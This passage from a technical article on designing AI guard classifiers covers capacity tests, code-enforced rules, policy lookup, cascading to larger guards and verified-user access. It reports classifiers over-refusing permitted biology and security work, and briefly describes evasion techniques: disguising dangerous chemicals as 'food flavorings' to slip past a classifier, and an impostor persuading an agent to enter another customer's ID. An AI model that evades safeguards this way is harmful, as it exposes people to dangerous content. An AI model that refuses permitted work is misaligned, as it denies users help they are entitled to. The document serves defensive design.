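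This design cannot fully test pair rules, because each set contains only three cases and an additive score can fit all three. A classifier that gives the skunk and the original caption one point each, gives their replacements zero, and flags any meme with more than 1.5 points will flag only the original. The dataset therefore catches a classifier that reads only the picture or only the caption, but not necessarily one that adds a separate score for each. A test of care assignments also needs the fourth case, in which both parts are replaced, and its verdict must match the original's so that no additive score can fit all four.

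### Can the classifier fit its own training cases?

The next test measures whether the network can reproduce the verdicts in its training data. If it can but fails on new cases, it has enough capacity to fit that many verdicts but generalises poorly. If it can't reproduce them, it may be too small, or the problem may be how it was trained.

As a control, the developer trains another copy of the network on the same inputs, with the verdicts shuffled at random. Shuffling removes any pattern linking them to the inputs, so the network has to memorise the verdicts.

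| Real table | Shuffled table | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| fits | fits | Enough storage for these cases; look at generalisation |
| fits | does not fit | The network is using a pattern in the rule |
| does not fit | fits | Look for identical inputs with conflicting labels |
| does not fit | does not fit | Too small, or badly trained |

The third row applies only if each distinct input in the shuffled table has a single verdict. If the same text appears twice in the real data with opposite labels, no network can fit both. Such conflicts usually mean that some context is still missing.

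The counting bound helps to interpret the last row. At 2 bits per parameter, fitting 100,000 random verdicts takes about 50,000 parameters. If a guard with 300 million parameters cannot fit them, the cause is much more likely to be its training than its size. This reasoning does not apply when the developer freezes most of the network. A linear classifier on fixed vectors with 1,024 entries can typically fit only about 2,000 random verdicts, however large the frozen network is.

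The memorisation experiments of Basareh and colleagues are the most careful example to follow for this test. To find the smallest adequate network, they started with a width of 32, halved it until training failed, and then used binary search to locate the boundary. They ran 60 trials of the training settings for each of two learning-rate schedules. Few guard developers will search so thoroughly, but without some search, a failure to fit is weak evidence that the classifier is too small.

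### A bound from the permission matrix

If a system encodes requesters and items separately, a developer can learn something about its limits without training anything. Bangachev and colleagues describe a spectral bound on the margin that a computer can calculate from the permission matrix. Give every cell a weight of zero or more, with the weights adding up to 1. Let J be the matrix of these weights, with a plus sign in allowed cells and a minus sign in forbidden ones. For N requesters and n items,

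margin ≤ ‖J‖ × √(N × n),

where ‖J‖ is the spectral norm of J.

If every cell has a margin of at least m, then the weighted average of the margins over all cells is also at least m. This average equals the sum of each entry of J times its matching inner product. For vectors of length 1, that sum cannot exceed ‖J‖ × √(N × n).

Any valid weights give a true bound, but some give a tighter bound than others. For the matrix of three nurses and three records, equal weights of 1/9 give 2/9 × 3, or about 0.67. Weights of 2/15 on each allowed cell and 1/15 on each forbidden cell give 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, which equals the best possible margin. Finding the best weights is a convex problem, so a computer can do it efficiently. The developer can also give unobserved cells a weight of zero, and the bound then holds whatever those cells' verdicts are.

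A very low bound means that separate vectors of any length will be fragile. For the 1,024 by 1,024 Hadamard matrix, the bound is 1/32, or about 0.03. Before attributing a low bound to the rule, the developer should check the table for clerical mistakes, because wrong cells can make an orderly rule look irregular.

A high bound is less informative because it doesn't prove that a good arrangement exists. The developer can look for such an arrangement by training free vectors directly on the table, preferably with the sigmoid loss that worked better for Bangachev's group. If free vectors of the guard's dimension fit the table with a comfortable margin but the guard's vectors do not, the dimension is large enough and the problem is in the encoders or their training.

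### Too little data or too small a model?

To separate these causes, the developer trains several sizes of one design on several amounts of data and measures the error on new cases. A simple model of the results is

error = E + a/W^α + b/D^β,

where W is the number of parameters, D is the number of training cases, and the other symbols are constants to estimate. More data shrinks only the last term, and a larger network only the middle one. E is what remains when both are plentiful, including the error floor and wrong labels.

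A classifier probably has too few parameters if its error stops falling with more training data but falls when a larger network is trained on the same data. The developer has to tune training separately at each size, because settings that suit one network may be poor for another. Larger models also tend to have been trained on more text before guard training, so their advantage may come from knowledge rather than capacity. How the network is enlarged matters too. Basareh and colleagues found that, at a fixed width and training budget, the number of facts a network could memorise grew more slowly than its number of layers. One curve that fits their data implies that doubling the layers increases the number of facts by only about 57%.

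In an informal check of this kind, Addagada found that a version of the guard with 304 million parameters scored only 0.3 points higher than the one with 184 million, and took this as a sign of too little data. That may be right, but wrong labels or missing context would also keep a larger model from doing better. Distinguishing these causes requires the other half of the test, which adds data at a fixed model size.

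A flat data curve also doesn't prove that a guard is too small. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) reports that a guard trained on just 500 examples with written reasoning came within 3% of one trained on the full dataset. More examples of the same kind would probably add little, but different examples might help. *SafetyPairs* (2025) changed unsafe pictures only in the feature that made them unsafe. The resulting pairs were harder for models to classify than ordinary test pictures, and adding them to training sets of 2 to 32 pictures per class helped lightweight guards learn from fewer examples.

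When test cases come from the same source as the training data, a larger model can score higher just by learning a shortcut more precisely. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) studied a dataset of real and fake news in which the publisher's style gave away the label. A transformer learned this shortcut more precisely than a simple linear model did, and ranked articles almost perfectly. When style stopped predicting the label, the transformer's average precision, a measure of ranking quality, fell 2.5 times as much as the linear model's. No publisher in the data had both real and fake articles, so nothing in training favoured the real rule over the shortcut. For a permission rule, the developer should therefore draw both curves using groups of four whose nurses and records did not appear in training.

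### Too few steps or too little storage?

If size seems to matter, the last test keeps the parameters fixed and gives the network more steps. The guard can write out its reasoning, or a program can split the policy into separate questions and combine the answers. A large improvement suggests that the network had the necessary knowledge but could not complete the reasoning in one pass. SafePyramid showed gains from both methods, though splitting a policy also makes it easier to read, which may explain part of that gain.

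When neither change helps, the network may lack a fact it was supposed to store. One can check by putting the fact in the prompt. If the guard then gives the right verdict, it can apply the rule but had not stored the fact. The fitting test shows whether it had enough capacity to store it.

A rule may need extra reasoning steps even if a model scores worse when it reasons first. In experiments by Xu, Wang and colleagues, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 72.2% on Hateful Memes when it learned to give only the label and 67.0% when it learned to explain first. They attribute the drop to interference between the two training goals. In *Yuvion VL*, the thinking version of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL scored 73.3 and the version that answers directly scored 68.8. After Alibaba's safety training, the order reversed, with the reasoning version at 72.9 and the direct one at 76.2.

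Training on written reasoning also adds information, because each example now explains its verdict. As a control, the developer can train another copy of the model on the same examples with the verdict placed before the explanation. This copy gets the same information but outputs its verdict before it writes any reasoning.

### An invented diagnosis

The results in this example are invented. A hospital's guard model has 400 million parameters in 24 layers and answers in a single pass. To decide whether a nurse may open a record, it has to follow up to three links: from the patient to the consultant, from the consultant to the ward, and from the ward to its nurses. It is wrong in 31% of test cases.

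Adding the three lists to the input lowers the error to 22%, so some context was missing. Two labellers agree on 98% of cases, which implies that wrong labels account for only about one point of the remaining error. The guard gets 37% of the groups of four entirely right, about as expected if its mistakes are independent at 78% accuracy. Its additive approximation is right in only 51% of cases, so the guard does use the combination of nurse and record. The guard also fits more than 99% of both its training cases and a shuffled table, so it can store that many verdicts.

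The developers then train two larger versions, one wider and one deeper, and tune each separately:

| Network | 10,000 training cases | 20,000 | 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million parameters, 24 layers | 24% | 22% | 22% |
| 800 million, 24 layers | 24% | 22% | 21% |
| 800 million, 48 layers | 19% | 14% | 12% |

Doubling the original network's data from 20,000 to 40,000 cases makes no difference. Doubling its parameters helps a lot if the network gets deeper, but barely helps if the number of layers stays the same. The original guard's errors fit this pattern, rising from 3% of cases with one link to 15% with two and 48% with three.

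Finally, the developers train the original network to write down each link before its verdict, and its error falls to 4%. A copy trained on the same examples with the verdict first is still wrong in 21% of cases, so the extra information in the examples does not explain the gain. The guard most likely has enough storage but too few steps to follow three links in a single pass. If the developers had compared only the first and last rows of the table, they would have chosen a network twice the size that makes three times as many errors as the original does when it writes out the links.

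## What can be done when a rule does not fit in a compact model?

If a guard model is too small for a rule, its developer can often move part of the work elsewhere instead of enlarging the model. Ordinary code can apply the rule, a database can store the permissions, and a larger model can handle the hard cases.

| Option | What leaves the guard's weights | Main cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
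| Checks in code | The logic of the rule | Someone has to state the rule exactly | Rules about tone, truth or common sense |
| Lookup | The list of permissions or policies | Keeping the list up to date | The model looks up the wrong record or policy |
| Separate questions | The work of combining rules | More calls to the model | A question omits an exception that matters |
| Two-stage screening | The hard cases | A larger model for some requests | A violation looks harmless to the cheap model |
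| Verified access | The judgement of who is asking | Identity checks and waiting times | Stolen accounts, and rules about pairs |

### Rules that ordinary code can enforce

In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) examined which rules for AI agents can be enforced with certainty by code. They used three benchmarks in which an agent acts by calling tools, which are programs that perform actions such as cancelling a ticket. The agent was GPT-5, which had the full policy in its prompt, and they tested it both with and without the code checks.

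| Benchmark | Agent's job | Rules code can enforce | Tasks with a violation, no checks | Tasks completed, without → with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | Airline customer service | 42 of 51 | 20% | 68% → 70% |
| CAR-bench | Voice assistant in a car | 17 of 18 | 21% | 59% → 72% |
| MedAgentBench | Electronic medical records | 34 of 57 | 23% | 59% → 67% |

Most of the checks are simple. For example, before the agent cancels a ticket, code compares the customer's ID with the ticket owner's. Such checks on the details of a tool call cover 81% of the enforceable airline rules, 65% of the car rules and 47% of the medical ones. Other simple methods include requiring the user to confirm before the tool runs and using fixed wording for important messages. Only 5 of the 93 enforceable rules need anything more elaborate, such as tracking the order of tool calls.

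The 33 rules that code could not enforce fall into four groups. Some concern tone, such as a rule that a medical assistant must stay neutral. Others forbid the agent from making things up, which code cannot detect in free text. A third group sets out a procedure, such as asking for a customer's details before the details of the trip. Code cannot check this because the agent asks the questions in conversation, without a tool call. The rest require common sense. For example, the airline agent may offer compensation only if the customer explicitly asks for it, and customers can ask in many ways.

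A developer can sometimes reword such a rule until code can enforce it. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tools until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". That version is precise, but it also blocks the tools for a customer who writes "I want my money back".

With the checks in place, violations of the enforceable rules fell to zero, because the code rejects every call that would break one. Agents also completed at least as many tasks as before, although the gain on τ²-Bench was too small to be statistically significant. Hong and colleagues think this is because a rejected call returns an error message that explains the problem, so the agent can try a permitted alternative. Using a stronger model also reduced violations, but by much less. Without the checks, GPT-4o broke a rule in 52% of the airline tasks and GPT-5 in 20%.

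The medical figures are less certain than the others. Language models wrote the medical policy, and the researchers left out ten of its enforceable rules because they lacked the medical knowledge needed to code them, such as which dosage units suit which drug. A network does not have to learn a rule that is written in code, but the person writing the code has to know the rule.

A language model can also write the checking code. *GuardAgent* (Xiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), an early system of this kind, uses a model to turn a written access policy into a plan and then into a program, which ordinary software runs. One test used 316 requests for information about intensive-care patients, each from a physician, a nurse or an administrator. The information is in ten databases, and each role may read only some of them. When an administrator asked for laboratory results, the program compared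 the databases needed with those an administrator may read, and refused the request. GuardAgent was right more than 98% of the time on this test, and more than 83% of the time on a test of web agents with rules such as "no car rental without a driving licence".

GuardAgent's programs run exactly as written, but the model writes a new program for each request and can misread the policy each time. Hong and colleagues therefore group GuardAgent with the methods that cannot guarantee compliance. A hospital whose policy rarely changes could have a model write the program once and a person check it.

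### Looking the permission up

A database can hold the care assignments that a guard would otherwise have to memorise. For 2,000 staff with 20 patients each, it needs 40,000 rows. Each row takes 11 bits for the staff member and 16 for the record, so the whole list fits in about 135 kilobytes. A network could store the same list in only about 250,000 parameters, so the database's main advantages are exact answers and easy updates. When a nurse changes wards, a clerk edits 20 rows and the guard does not need retraining.

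Once the facts are known, one line of code can apply the formula for the hospital's three rules. The database can supply the care assignment, the consent and a label for psychiatric notes, and a form can show whether the nurse entered a reason. The emergency is harder to establish, because a model that has to infer it from the nurse's message may again treat the word "urgent" as proof. The hospital could instead add a button for emergency access and review every use afterwards. This would give the code a definite input, but no one would check the nurse's claim until the review.

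The model also has to identify the record. Suppose nurses make 10,000 requests a day in ordinary language, and 500 of those are for records they may not open. The nurse's identity comes from her login, and the model picks the right record 98% of the time. When it picks the wrong record, that patient often has a similar name or a bed on the same ward, so suppose 30% of the wrong records belong to another of the nurse's own patients. For simplicity, only the basic care rule applies.

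| | Right record | Wrong record, her patient | Wrong record, not her patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,500 permitted requests | 9,310 allowed | 57 allowed | 133 refused |
| 500 forbidden requests | 490 refused | 3 allowed | 7 refused |

The database makes no mistakes, yet the system refuses 133 permitted requests and approves three forbidden ones. If another program fetches the record the nurse actually asked for, those three approvals show her records she has no right to see. If the code instead fetches the record it checked, she sees only her own patients' records, but 60 requests a day bring up the wrong patient, which could lead to a dangerous mistake in treatment. Asking the nurse to confirm the patient's name and date of birth would catch most of these errors.

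Taking the nurse's name from her message would be worse, because anyone could claim to be Nurse Baker. Some of the checks by Hong and colleagues have a similar weakness. Six of the 16 airline tools needed extra details for the check, such as the customer's ID, which the agent supplied. If an impostor persuades the agent to enter the real owner's ID, the check passes and the violation rate stays at zero despite the error.

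A guard can look up the policy as well as the permission. In *RePolicy*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter guard to read an agent's actions alongside short descriptions of the available policies. The guard chooses up to five policies, receives their full text and then gives its verdict. As the library grew from 10 policies to 50, the rate at which the guard retrieved the right policy fell from about 99.4% to 97.1%, but its average F1 score on six agent-safety benchmarks rose from 86.1 to 87.9.

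Choosing the wrong policy may have done little harm there because several policies can forbid the same dangerous act. It would matter more in the hospital, where the ward policy allows maximum doses and the app policy forbids them. The software already has the source of each message, ward or app, so ordinary code should choose between those two policies. Retrieval accounts for only a small part of the guard's improvement. The original model scored 58.5, a version trained without policy selection scored 85.8, and the finished guard scored 88.2.

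### Asking one question at a time

Splitting a long policy into separate questions and using a program to combine the answers greatly helped OpenAI's guards on SafePyramid. However, someone has to split the policy. Hong and colleagues, for example, broke 20 medical requirements into 43 parts that they could check separately.

Asking the guard about facts is safer than asking it about violations. The answer to "Did the nurse enter a reason?" does not depend on any other rule, and code can put it into the formula. If the question is "Did the nurse break the rule on care assignments?", the guard may get it wrong unless the question includes the emergency exception.

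Asking about each rule separately also requires more calls. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes a labelling system that makes one call for every combination of conversation and category. If a policy has K rules and P tokens and the conversation has C tokens, a single call processes P + C tokens, while K separate calls, each containing one rule, process P + KC in total. With 30 rules, a 3,000-token policy and a 2,000-token conversation, separate calls process 63,000 tokens instead of 5,000.

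Developers can reduce the time and computation these calls take. They can run the calls at the same time, and if they put the conversation first in every prompt, the server can process it once and reuse the result. PolicyLM, the live-chat guard that Ponak and colleagues describe, scores several categories in a single pass, but it then has to process the whole policy at once.

False alarms also accumulate across questions. If each of 30 questions wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations, and the errors are independent, the program flags about 26% of harmless conversations (1 − 0.99³⁰) for at least one rule. Keeping the total near 1% requires a false-alarm rate of about 0.03% per question.

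### Passing hard cases to a larger model

*A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* distinguishes routing, which picks one model for each query, from cascading, which runs larger and larger models until one gives a satisfactory answer. If a cheap guard reads everything and passes a share p of requests to a larger one, the average cost per request is

cost of the cheap guard + p × cost of the larger guard.

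If a compact guard costs a twentieth as much to run as a larger one and sends it 10% of requests, the average cost per request is 15% of the larger guard's. Those 10% take longer because both models must process them. If most requests need the larger guard, the compact one saves little, and using a single model is simpler. This choice and how to set thresholds are covered in a guide that ROOST and the safety company Musubi published in October 2026, which Ponak and colleagues introduce. The guide advises developers to compare models by their accuracy on the operator's own policy, their cost at the operator's scale, their speed, and how easily they adapt when the policy changes.

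Large AI companies already screen traffic in two stages. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google DeepMind, describes a probe that scores the main model's hidden states against two thresholds. A language model decides when the score falls between them. *Exstill* (2026) reports that the probe sends about 8% of traffic to the language model, and that the combination beats the language model alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. That saving is surprisingly large when 8% of traffic still reaches the language model. If cost is proportional to length, those inputs would have to be at most a quarter of the average length.

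Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a probe that screens all traffic to a Claude model and sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. The system adds about 1% to the computation, compared with 23.7% for the company's earlier classifiers, and during a month of use it refused 0.05% of harmless queries. Many false alarms from the probe are acceptable because the system sends a flagged exchange to the stronger classifier instead of refusing it immediately.

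A cascade fails when the cheap guard is confident and wrong. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) sets out a common rule for passing cases on. If s is the cheap guard's estimate of the probability of a violation, the larger guard takes the case when

|s − 0.5| < δ,

where δ sets the width of the uncertain zone. Suppose the hospital's cheap guard reads the request and the record but has no care list, and 5% of requests are forbidden. Nothing in the text separates these from the others, so the guard's best estimate is 0.05 every time. With δ = 0.15, the larger guard takes only scores between 0.35 and 0.65. It therefore receives no requests at all, and every forbidden disclosure goes through, even if the larger guard has the care list and would have caught them all. With δ above 0.45, it receives every request and the saving disappears.

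Better calibration, which means making the scores match the true frequencies, would not help, because the compact guard in this example is already perfectly calibrated. Exactly 5% of the requests it scores at 0.05 are violations. Its error floor applies to every request it does not pass to the larger guard, however capable the larger guard is.

A developer can choose which cases to send to a larger guard model by subject instead of by apparent harm, as OpenAI does for biology and self-harm. A hospital could send it every request that mentions an emergency or psychiatric notes. A small guard can often recognise that a rule has an exception even if it cannot apply the exception correctly. But the larger guard cannot catch a violation that the small one does not pass on. If the small guard passes on 90% of violations and the larger one catches 95% of those, the system catches 85.5% of all violations.

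The screening model also needs enough context to detect a problem. Attackers got past Anthropic's earlier classifiers by having Claude call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", which looked harmless when a classifier checked only the response. A new classifier that checks the response together with the prompt cut successful attacks by more than half. It needed 50% more computation, so the company put a stage that uses less computation in front of it.

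Another approach is to train a model to choose which cases to pass to a larger guard. *SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combines the 1-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama Guard 3 with a small network, the router, trained to recognise cases that the small guard gets wrong and the large one gets right. On six benchmarks, the router found these cases with an average F1 score of 50.5. Selecting the cases where the small guard was uncertain scored 34.6, and calibrating the guard beforehand, by any of three methods, lowered the score to between 25.9 and 31.1. The small guard's uncertainty can show that it may be wrong, but not whether the large guard would do better.

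Lee and colleagues also calculated what a perfect router could achieve on one benchmark. It would send only 5.27% of cases to the large guard and reach an F1 score of 81.5, compared with 67.0 for the small guard alone and 70.9 for the large one. This overstates what routing can achieve, because the perfect router uses the correct labels to choose whichever guard is right. If each guard's answer were a separate coin toss, such a router would still be right 75% of the time. Both guards also have fixed taxonomies, so the 5.27% figure doesn't show what share of context-dependent cases need a larger model. Like any probe, the trained router can't use the requester's identity if the small guard's internal vector doesn't contain it.

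Delay is a separate problem. OpenAI sometimes lets the user see a response before its reasoning model has finished checking it, and intervenes if the model finds a violation. That may work for a long conversation, but a hospital cannot take back a record once the wrong person has read it.

### Access for verified users

A model cannot judge some requests from their text alone, because the right response depends on who is asking. A security tester and a criminal may use the same words to ask for an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. OpenAI acknowledges that restrictions on such requests have made legitimate work harder. AI companies therefore verify some users and loosen the safeguards on their accounts.

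Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, has three tiers:

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Individuals and organisations | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised attacks on systems, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
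| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

Applicants prove their identity with official documents, and most have to let the company retain their data. Extortion, denial-of-service attacks and some other activities remain forbidden in every tier. Anthropic warns that its classifiers may still block some permitted work.

The tiers seem to work like clearance levels, with each one allowing everything in the tier below. An additive score can express this rule, so the classifier needs little capacity for it. But whether a tester may attack a particular company's system is a pair rule, which the tier alone does not determine. Anthropic requires a separate approval for work on customers' systems, and in-house red teams must confirm that someone with authority over the system has approved each test in advance.

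A better classifier can handle many biology questions without knowing who is asking. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its classifier sent almost all biology questions to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that rewriting the classifier's rules and retraining it reduced these diversions by about 85%. It now lets through everyday questions about symptoms and laboratory results, which it can identify as harmless from the text alone. Virology and toxicology remain restricted because the same work can serve a vaccine or a weapon. For those subjects, the company turned to verified access instead of a finer classifier.

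Information about an account can also make the rules stricter. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the Astra model refuses a wider range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that the company considers higher risk. If the company wrongly rated an account as higher risk, the model would refuse requests it should answer, even if it applied the stricter rule perfectly.

Verification identifies users by their account instead of by the text they write, so anyone who steals a verified account gets its permissions. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, individual members of OpenAI's programme have had to log in with a hardware-backed passkey since 1 September 2026. Those who don't can still use ChatGPT, but only with the access of an ordinary account.
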